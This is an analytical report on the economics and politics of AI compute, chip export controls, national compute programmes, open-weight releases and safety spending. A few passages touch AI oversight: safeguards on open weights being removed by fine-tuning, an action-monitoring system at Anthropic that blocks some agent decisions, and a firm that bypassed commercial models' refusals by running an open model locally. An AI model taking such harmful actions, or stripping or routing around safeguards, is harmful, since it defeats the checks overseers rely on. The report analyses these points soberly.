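| Use | Yearly loss without Nvidia | Damage from a cut-off | Expected damage at p = 25% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $6 billion | $15 billion | $3.75 billion | import |
| Inference | $4 billion | $45 billion | $11.25 billion | refuse |

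This split matches the instructions that officials reportedly gave companies in July 2026.

However, chips keep working after a cut-off, unlike imported gas, which a country burns as it arrives. A planner who fears losing access might therefore buy as many H200s as possible while Washington allows it. Refusing them makes sense as insurance only if imports do lasting damage, by taking customers from Chinese chipmakers, tying developers to Nvidia's software or giving Washington a way to disable the chips remotely. The regulator raised the risk of remote disabling in its complaint about the H20, but no public evidence has confirmed that claim.

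The use of foreign data centres also fits the insurance explanation badly. After a dispute, a Chinese company can keep a chip it owns in Shanghai but can suddenly lose access to one it rents in Malaysia. Beijing nonetheless seems to have tolerated such rentals, and it had companies keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland.

Even if Beijing's motive was insurance against a cutoff of chip supplies, it would seem to value autonomy for its own sake only if it was willing to lose more than the probability of a cutoff (p) times the loss a cutoff would cause (C). Nobody outside the government knows what values it gives p and C.

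### Protecting an infant industry

A government might also keep foreign chips out so that domestic companies can improve by making and selling their own, which economists call infant-industry protection. This is an economic objective because the aim is a more profitable industry later, and it could be worthwhile even if there were no risk of foreign supply being cut off.

Suppose China gives up $10 billion a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about $38 billion today. If its chipmakers then earn an extra $8 billion a year indefinitely, the gain is worth about $50 billion today and the policy succeeds. If they earn an extra $5 billion a year, the gain is worth only $31 billion and China would have done better to import.

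Press accounts give both motives. Fortune reports that Beijing wanted to cultivate local suppliers, while CNA emphasises its reluctance to depend on American technology. If Washington could credibly guarantee supplies for ten years, insurance against a cut-off would be worth much less and Beijing should admit more chips, whereas a government protecting an infant industry would still keep them out. Admitting equally good chips from a country unlikely to cut off supplies would also suggest that insurance was the motive.

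The $35 billion of RTX Pro 5500 orders could become useful evidence, because if Beijing lets in 3 million American cards, it will be giving up part of the market it supposedly wants to protect, and companies will still depend on Nvidia. But the reports cover only orders, and Beijing could stop the cards at the border as it did the H200s.

A third possibility is that Beijing was bargaining. Nvidia had asked Washington for permission to sell Blackwell chips, and if China had accepted the older H200 in large numbers, Washington would have been under less pressure to agree. A buyer who holds out for a better product has an ordinary economic aim. This explanation would be more convincing if Beijing had offered to buy Blackwells in bulk, but nobody has reported such an offer.

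### Evidence on the controls' effects

The controls raised prices but did not keep all the chips out of China. CNA's sources said that small quantities of H200s had entered the country through intermediaries and indirect routes. Sellers on the mainland also offered Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each, although Nvidia has never had permission to export those chips to China. Asking prices don't prove that any servers were sold, but regular quotes suggest that some sellers could deliver them.

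Nvidia's sales by country are weak evidence about smuggling. In the quarter to July 2025, customers with Singapore billing addresses bought $10.1 billion of its products, 80% more than a year earlier. Nvidia said it almost always shipped these products elsewhere and that 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed to Singapore came from US-based customers. Billing addresses therefore don't show where chips were shipped, and none of these figures show where a chip went after its first owner resold it.

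China's own chip production has not ended the shortage. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but his estimate is now old, and he was defending the controls when he gave it. In October 2026 buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. This is better evidence of a shortage, because they would not pay that much if they could get enough comparable Chinese chips.

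Chinese developers have given different accounts of the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In May 2025 Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Lau had a reason to reassure shareholders, but both accounts could be true, since a company that had stockpiled chips could have enough while a smaller one was short.

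The effect on Chinese models is harder to isolate. If GLM-5.3 came as close to Mythos as Anthropic warned, the controls did not keep every Chinese developer far behind. But Chinese developers could also rent banned chips abroad and train on the outputs of American models. Without the controls, they might have caught up sooner.

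## National programmes to build compute

China's government limited imports of American chips so that the country would depend on them less. Most other governments have no chipmaker that could replace Nvidia, so they buy American chips and try to control the data centres instead. They often call this "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build and run on infrastructure it controls. Nvidia has promoted the idea to governments for years and sells most of the chips they need for it.

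### Three public programmes

The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are data centres big enough to train and run very large models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion in public money and €20 billion or more in private money. Private consortia will build and run the sites. The EU and its member states will pay by buying computing time for five years, mainly for researchers, public bodies and small firms.

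Britain's AI Research Resource is a set of publicly funded supercomputers at universities. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, subsidises chip rental instead of building data centres. The government pays up to 40% of the bill when an approved user rents chips from an approved private company in India.

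| | EU gigafactories | UK AI Research Resource | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | up to €10 billion | £300 million at first, then over £1 billion promised in 2025 | about $1.25 billion, under half of it for compute |
| Stated purpose | "sovereignty as an AI continent" | to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" | affordable compute for Indian developers |
| Capacity | at least 600,000 H100 equivalents planned, none built | about 6,500 chips in 2025 | about 38,000 chips by the end of 2025 |
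| Price of use | bidders propose an hourly price | free for approved projects | about ₹65 (€0.65) an hour on average |

(The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that the EU uses as its unit of capacity. The British and Indian totals mix stronger and weaker chips.)

The EU already has smaller facilities. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) lists 19 "AI Factories" and 13 outposts, with free support for start-ups and small firms. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has computing power equivalent to about 24,000 H100 chips.

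The EU's AI gigafactories are behind schedule. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but in October, after receiving none, the EU moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That alone proves little, because companies often bid in the last few days. But in early November the EU moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027. For large sites, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the official notice from the EU's supercomputing body, still lists 3 December, while El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives an extended deadline of 30 December.

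### What a GPU-hour costs at home

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which sets out the terms for bidders, estimates that each AI gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion in investment. A large one must eventually have computing power equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 150 megawatts of electrical power. Owning and renting are easiest to compare by the GPU-hour, or one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) running for one hour.

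Suppose such a site costs €5 billion: €4 billion for computing equipment that lasts five years and €1 billion for buildings and power connections that last twenty. Investors want a return of 8% a year, and electricity costs €100 per megawatt-hour. Staff, software and maintenance cost €300 million a year. If customers use 70% of the available hours, the site sells 613 million GPU-hours a year.

| Cost | Per year | Per GPU-hour |
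|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | €1,002 million | €1.63 |
| Buildings and power connections | €102 million | €0.17 |
| Electricity | €131 million | €0.21 |
| Staff, software and maintenance | €300 million | €0.49 |
| Total | €1,535 million | €2.50 |

A commercial provider might rent out the same capacity for €2 an hour, which is within the range that specialised cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025. At that price, a state that built the site for its own use would pay a premium of €0.50 an hour, or 25%, which comes to about €310 million a year. The premium would be worth paying as insurance to remove a 1% yearly chance of losing access to compute if the loss would cost more than €31 billion.

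The premium depends heavily on how busy the machines are:

| Share of hours used | Cost per GPU-hour | Compared with renting at €2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €3.50 | 75% more |
| 70% | €2.50 | 25% more |
| 90% | €1.95 | 3% less |

Location matters much less. If electricity cost half as much, the site would save only 11 cents an hour. A commercial provider can be cheaper mainly because it has many customers to fill its machines, while a government with a few hundred research projects may leave some of its own idle. (A government that rented capacity on a five-year contract would also pay for idle hours, so the comparison is with renting by the hour.)

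Newer chips would lower the cost. The EU rates one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as equal to 7.26 H100s, so fewer than 14,000 would be enough for a large site, and €5 billion could probably buy much more than the minimum. But cloud companies buy the same chips, so the rental price of a given amount of computing should fall as well. A shortage would raise the rental price, and if it reached €2.50, the premium at 70% use would disappear.

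To keep the machines busy, the EU may spend up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure on computing time, and member states have to at least match it. In the example, that makes €1.36 billion over five years, which would buy about 16% of the site's capacity at €2 an hour. If private customers use another 70%, the average cost per hour sold falls to €2.05 and the site nearly breaks even. If they use only 50%, the average cost is €2.67, and the site loses €0.67 on each hour it sells.

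### What the designs suggest about motives

Governments give three kinds of reasons for these programmes. The first is market failure, which includes underfunded basic research and tight credit. For example, a start-up with a good idea but no assets may not get a loan to train a model. The second is security of supply. The third is political standing, which includes prestige and a say when other countries make the rules.

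If the programmes were meant only to correct a market failure, the cheapest remedy would usually be a voucher for computing time that a researcher could spend with any provider in any country. None of the three programmes offers one. India comes closest, because it ties the subsidy to the user and has private companies compete to supply the chips. But the chips have to be in India. That rule doesn't help a start-up that is short of money, though it makes sense if the government also worries about losing access to foreign data centres.

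Britain gives approved projects free computing time, which suits research whose benefits spread widely. It could have rented that time, so its choice to own the machines suggests some interest in autonomy. But that interest was not very firm. In 2024 a new government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised to expand the programme, saying nobody had budgeted for it, and restored the expansion a year later.

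The EU's gigafactory rules point most clearly to autonomy as a goal, since a programme meant only to give European researchers cheap computing would not need them. Each gigafactory must be in a member state, and EU citizens or entities must control the company that leads the consortium. Data from its core operations must stay in the EU, and a public body must approve any substantial change of ownership.

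Autonomy counts for less once a bid has met the basic conditions. "EU added value", the criterion that includes strategic autonomy, is worth 60 of the 100 points for impact. Impact makes up 20% of the quality score, and quality makes up half of the final score. The criterion therefore accounts for 6% of the final score, compared with 25% for the price of computing time.

The rules also contain a large exception that lets an American cloud company become an "anchor customer" of a gigafactory and sell services from its share of the machines without meeting most of the sovereignty conditions, although users must still be screened. In March the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked the EU to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud companies held a dominant position. The tender stops such companies from leading a consortium but not from becoming a site's main customers.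 EuroHPC JU argues for letting them in on the grounds that they can make a site commercially viable early on. The arithmetic above makes this a serious argument, because a site without enough customers would lose money.

The chips in Europe's planned AI gigafactories will be American, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Bidders are expected to plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. Because installed chips keep working, a gigafactory would protect Europe against losing access to rented machines abroad, but not against a ban on replacement chips.

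In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and European customers lost access to them. Having more chips in Europe would not have restored that access. Customers could have used those chips to run open-weight models, which would have given them some protection if those models were good enough.

Political standing is harder to detect, but one sign is a preference for spreading sites across countries. Cross-border bids can earn extra marks for serving more countries, and a multi-country project may have only one site in each. According to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, one Nordic and Baltic consortium plans to divide its capacity among Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Large training runs work best when chips are close together, so spreading them out may reduce performance. The consortium argues that it makes the system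 more resilient, which is a security reason, but it also gives each government a site to show its voters.

### Criticism of the gigafactories

The most damaging criticism comes from potential bidders. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report, citing three unnamed participants, that companies doubt the business model because few European firms want to rent computing power to train their own models. TelecomTV reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics. If they are right, the market-failure argument is weaker than it looks. Subsidised computing would help a start-up that wants to train a model but can't borrow the money, but if few firms want to train models at all, most of the capacity will stand idle.

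The companies also doubt that the money will arrive. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion share is available now, and the rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that politicians have not agreed. A consortium has to commit to a full-scale site anyway. Under the tender, public money can go towards the whole computing infrastructure (Fakti.bg says it covers only AI chips), but the consortium has to pay for buildings and running costs.

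Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand. EuroHPC JU describes it similarly but more favourably, calling the public sector an anchor customer that reduces the risk for private investors. This arrangement protects taxpayers from owning obsolete machines, but it also leaves the decision to build with investors, who will build only if they expect a profit. A government that wanted the machines whatever the cost would have built them itself.

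Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the latest delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, and that she hoped projects would start within a year. She also said the Commission had expected four or five proposals at the first, informal stage and received 77. Those were expressions of interest, which took little effort to send.

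The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, complained in 2024 that the EU coordinated poorly with member states on AI and that investment lagged behind the world leaders. In principle, the gigafactories address the lag in investment. The delays suggest that coordination is still a problem, because no site can win a contract until its host government has promised its share.

### The American deal in the Gulf

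In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the US. G42, the UAE's national AI company, is building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

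Little of the UAE's planned compute capacity exists yet. The first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that they are almost finished. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) is more cautious about progress and says that everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

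Profit easily explains the companies' motive. Nvidia sells chips there, and OpenAI gets capacity in a country that can supply electricity quickly, while a new data centre in the US may wait years for a grid connection. OpenAI also gains customers and perhaps investors. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports new agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investors and energy companies, and talks with regional funds about joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

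The US government also wanted the Gulf states to use American chips and cloud services. Officials including David Sacks argued that if America refused to sell advanced chips to friendly countries, those countries would eventually build on Chinese technology. But the government feared that the chips could reach China. In November 2025 it approved exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. By the EU's conversion table, that is about 159,000 H100s, well above the minimum for a finished large gigafactory.

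The conditions help to distinguish the two motives. A company that only wanted to sell chips would prefer fewer restrictions on who could buy and use them, while a government that only wanted to keep chips from China would have refused the deal or kept it small. Approving large sales with conditions is consistent with wanting to keep an ally on American technology, but also with simply wanting exports and Emirati investment. Because the same sales serve both purposes, we can't tell from the deal how much money Washington would give up for influence.

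The UAE has gained computing power but little autonomy, because it needs American licenses for the chips. The country's aim may be largely economic. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export.

War has since made the project more expensive. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. The National, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and cooling. Domestic data centres give a state less secure access to compute when they are within range of missiles, and a European customer renting capacity in the UAE would have to factor that risk into the price.

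## Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and competitors can run it without paying. The developer also loses control over misuse, because users can strip out the safeguards with a little extra training and, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, nobody can recall the copies. The paper adds that most developers keep the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can run and change the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

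Meta, OpenAI and most of the leading Chinese developers have published weights anyway.

### Why a free model can be profitable

Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Cheap petrol helps sell cars, and a cheap AI model helps sell whatever people need to use it. A company that earns its money from cloud computing, hardware or advertising can therefore gain from a free model.

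Suppose an hour of AI work requires a model and computing power. A specialist firm rents out the model for $2, and cloud companies sell the computing power for $2, which costs them $1 to supply. At the combined price of $4, customers buy 600 million hours a year. If the model were free, they would buy 1 billion. A cloud company with half the market would then make a profit of $500 million a year instead of $300 million, so it would gain $200 million a year by publishing a model as good as the specialist's. A cloud company with 5% of the market would gain only $20 million a year.

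The larger cloud company could instead sell the model. It should do so if it could earn $300 million a year that way, but should publish if it could earn only $50 million. The cost of training doesn't affect this choice, because the company has already spent the money.

This argument predicts that companies with a large complementary business will publish weights, stop when a model becomes valuable enough to sell, and give away small models before large ones. It also predicts that a company with only models to sell will keep them closed unless a competitor has already published an equally good one. In that case nobody would pay much for the model, so the company loses little by giving it away.

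### Meta's change of course

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and its Llama models fit the complement argument well. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. According to Commey, Meta claimed that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B model at about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that wide adoption would benefit Meta too.

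The Llama license also suggests a commercial motive. Almost anyone could use the models for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, had to ask Meta for permission. A company publishing models purely on principle would have had little reason to add this restriction.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), and kept its weights closed. Meta still had its advertising business, so on the complement argument alone we would have expected another open model. Profit can explain the change only if Meta now expected to earn more from a closed model, or wanted to keep its methods from competitors. That is plausible, because the previous model, Llama 4, had disappointed, and a company gives up little by releasing a weak model. But nobody outside Meta knows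 what it expected Muse Spark to earn, and the profit explanation is weak because it could be made to fit either decision afterwards.

In August Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg also called for lower US barriers to open models, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta kept its best model and gave away a smaller one, as the complement argument predicts, but a company worried about misuse would do the same, since small models can usually do less harm. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it published as its models approached superintelligence.

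Chinese models could help distinguish between the two motives. If they match Muse Spark and Meta still keeps it closed, fear of misuse becomes a weaker explanation, because criminals could download the Chinese models instead.

### OpenAI's free models

OpenAI sells access to its models. After publishing GPT-2's weights in 2019, it published no other language model's weights until August 2025, when it released two models under the name gpt-oss. The larger model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes.

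When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it had few sales of similarly capable models to lose, because DeepSeek and others were already giving such models away. Some companies can't send their data to an outside provider, so they would never have bought OpenAI's hosted service. OpenAI could reach them with gpt-oss and keep selling its stronger models to everyone else.

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the launch of OpenAI's open-weight model days before it was due, to allow more safety tests. He explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. Before publishing them, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve.

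The postponement lasted about three weeks and lost OpenAI almost no sales, since the product was free, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to keep working on its model, because Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had published its strong Kimi K2 model the same week.

### Why Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and six smaller versions in January 2025, under a license that allows commercial use. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have also published weights. China's commerce ministry says people have downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), though one developer may account for many downloads.

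Under the complement argument, Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, should be the most open of these companies, and start-ups that earn their revenue mainly from selling model access should be the most closed. But in spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, concluded in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Alibaba had made a business decision rather than followed an official instruction. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

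A better profit-based explanation for the start-ups is that they want to enter foreign markets. A European bank may refuse to send its data to an unknown company in Beijing but agree to run a downloaded model on its own machines. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies as gaining trust, brand recognition and users around the world "at the cost of revenue". Alibaba needs this less because it is already well known. Yoon suggested in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (March 2025) that Alibaba and other large companies might eventually restrict access to earn revenue and protect their intellectual property.

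Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that a company can publish weights and still keep many customers. Moonshot sold hosted access from the first day and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so most users still have to pay somebody to host it, though they can choose a large cloud company instead of Moonshot.

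China's chip shortage reduces the sales that developers lose by publishing weights. A developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers loses no sales when those customers run the model on their own chips. Alibaba has more computing power to sell, which fits its decision to withhold the weights of its best models. But the shortage doesn't explain why developers charge nothing for weights, since they could license them to foreign cloud companies for a fee. Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud.

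State policy poorly explains how Chinese developers began publishing model weights. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by the developers' success, so the leaders probably hadn't planned it. Official encouragement came later. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Alibaba still kept its next flagship model closed, so it evidently didn't take his words as an order.

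DeepSeek is the most likely of these companies to have a non-economic objective. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one and that giving brought a company honour. He added that it made the company attractive, presumably to researchers, which is a commercial benefit. But a founder with a hedge fund behind him can publish for honour alone more easily than a start-up that depends on outside investors.

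### Beijing's draft export rules

Chinese open models can give Beijing influence abroad even if their developers earn nothing from them, because a country that builds on these models may come to depend on the next version. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten used some funding from a Japanese government programme to build a model on DeepSeek's V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

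In 2026, however, Beijing began to consider limits. In early July The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* carried a Reuters report that commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need a license to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that meets one of three tests:

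- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures, such as performance or usage.

ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, while four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. More will follow if developers carry out their plans. Alibaba wants to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

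The draft is lenient towards open-source models. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licenses for new open-source releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says these licenses would let exports go ahead as soon as the exporter registers. But a developer that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would need an ordinary license. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the controls don't cover selling access over the internet.

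A government concerned only with misuse would probably be stricter about free weights than about a sale to one known customer, because it can investigate the customer but can't monitor everyone who downloads a file. One concerned only with protecting trade secrets would also be strictest about free copies. The leniency toward free weights therefore suggests that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread. It may also reflect lobbying. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a state-media post in which two lawyers say the draft includes several changes that companies had asked for.

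The government could still use the automatic license to stop a release. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is allowing open releases to continue while making clear that it can stop them. Singer and Sheehan hypothesized in 2025 that China's leaders promote growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. The draft appeared three months after Kimi K3 briefly topped a coding leaderboard, which fits this pattern, although one case can't confirm it.

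The controls were still a proposal as of 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately in October. The state-media post reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then published models without trouble.

The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for creating malicious code, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot already reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they released in November. If they did so because of the draft, the objective was the government's. But they may also have worried about their reputations, since the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

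### Washington's case for open models

The US government has also argued for open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives economic reasons first. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on its supplier, companies and agencies can use one with data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics need open models for research. The plan then gives a strategic reason: open models could become global standards, so the administration wants the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

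The plan leaves the decision to publish with developers and doesn't offer to pay them to publish. It promises researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, which would correct a market failure even if the government didn't care about American values. The government has therefore stated a political objective without showing that it would give up much for it. OpenAI published gpt-oss thirteen days after the plan came out, but it had announced the project in March, so the plan can't have been the original reason for the release.

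American open models also help China, because Chinese developers can download them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited it. Webster notes that the leading American developers don't publish their best models, so nobody has seen whether Washington would let them. After the June order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, officials seem unlikely to let anyone publish a model with similar cyber abilities.

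### Who has to wait for a withheld model

The harm from publishing a model depends on what people could have obtained without it. Commey's model is based on the observation that withholding a model delays only those who have no substitute. Skilled adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, may steal a similar model, copy one or use a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, may have none of these options.

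In the model, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70, which means that adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. The adversaries' advantage is the extra time they have access, with later years counting for less:

A_S − A_D = (1/ρ) × [λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) − λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)]

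Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35. The first fraction is then 0.731 and the second 0.667, so the advantage is 0.18 discounted years, or about two months. Each fraction rises with its own λ, so withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

At the baseline rates, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year, so publishing a model equally useful to both would help defenders more. That is not enough to justify publishing, because it would also help opportunistic attackers who lack the skill or money to find a substitute.

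Commey compares four policies by their total effect on society, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | severe misuse, adversaries slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | fairly high misuse, broad access valuable to defenders | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | moderate misuse | 43.6% |
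| Open weights with few restrictions | very little misuse | 6.8% |

In the baseline, giving selected defenders a 1.72-year head start is slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards, even though adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey warns against treating that number as a recommendation, because the model caps the head start at two years.

Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions, and in 32.3% with a wider range. These shares are not probabilities, and all the parameters are assumptions. Nobody has measured how long defenders or attackers take to find a substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025, but both defenders and attackers can download the open models.

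Open models can help defenders, as one did after the Hugging Face break-in. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code, so it finished the work with Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Attackers also use open models, including the hackers who used DeepSeek's model in 14 countries.

A developer's motives for publishing a model are also harder to identify once a competitor has published an equally good one, because the developer then loses fewer sales by publishing and also adds less harm. OpenAI had both reasons to publish gpt-oss after DeepSeek's release.

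### How well profit predicted these choices

Profit motives predicted which models a company would publish better than they predicted which companies would publish. Meta and OpenAI released the weights of smaller models and withheld those of their best ones, and both had good commercial reasons. But the complement argument, that companies give models away to increase demand for the other products they sell, would have predicted the wrong order of the Chinese developers. Market entry and chip shortages explain that order only when added after the fact.

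Politics adds little to the explanation of why these companies first published weights, but it increasingly affects whether they can continue. A start-up's profit motive will no longer predict what it releases if Beijing refuses it a license to publish. If Beijing keeps approving releases but the start-ups close their models once they have enough chips and foreign customers, profit will explain both that decision and their earlier openness.

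## What firms and governments spend on safety

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model by about three weeks to test it, and the testing used staff and computing power that the company could have put into new products. Safety work takes staff, compute, money and time. No frontier company publishes figures for all four, so outsiders cannot add them up.

Much safety spending also improves the product. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' data, so even a company indifferent to public safety would pay to stop the leaks. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. Filters against misuse can also earn money, because they let a company sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back.

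Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is hard to classify for the same reason. In August 2026, roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents ran at once on the company's busiest internal platform, and software checked every action before an agent took it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the software blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Some of those actions might have harmed outsiders, but others would only have damaged Anthropic's own systems, which any company would pay to prevent.

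A broad enough definition of safety spending could include almost everything. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Anthropic contends it needs more powerful AI to make AI safer. By that reasoning, the cost of the next big training run would count partly as safety spending.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as the work that counted as safety.

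Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. When computing power advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A share of compute also understates the safety effort because safety research depends more on people and less on chips than large training runs do. However, Anthropic chose the week and decided which projects qualified. It plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor these measurements, which would make later figures more credible.

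Anthropic's prospectus doesn't turn the 6% into dollars. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reported that the September draft did not disclose how much the company spent on safety research. The public version from October gives total spending on computing and infrastructure, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. That sum includes the cost of running Claude for customers. A rough estimate of safety compute therefore depends on how much of it went to research and development:

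| Share of compute spending on research and development | Safety compute, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $134 million | 0.8% |
| 50% | $269 million | 1.6% |
| 75% | $403 million | 2.5% |

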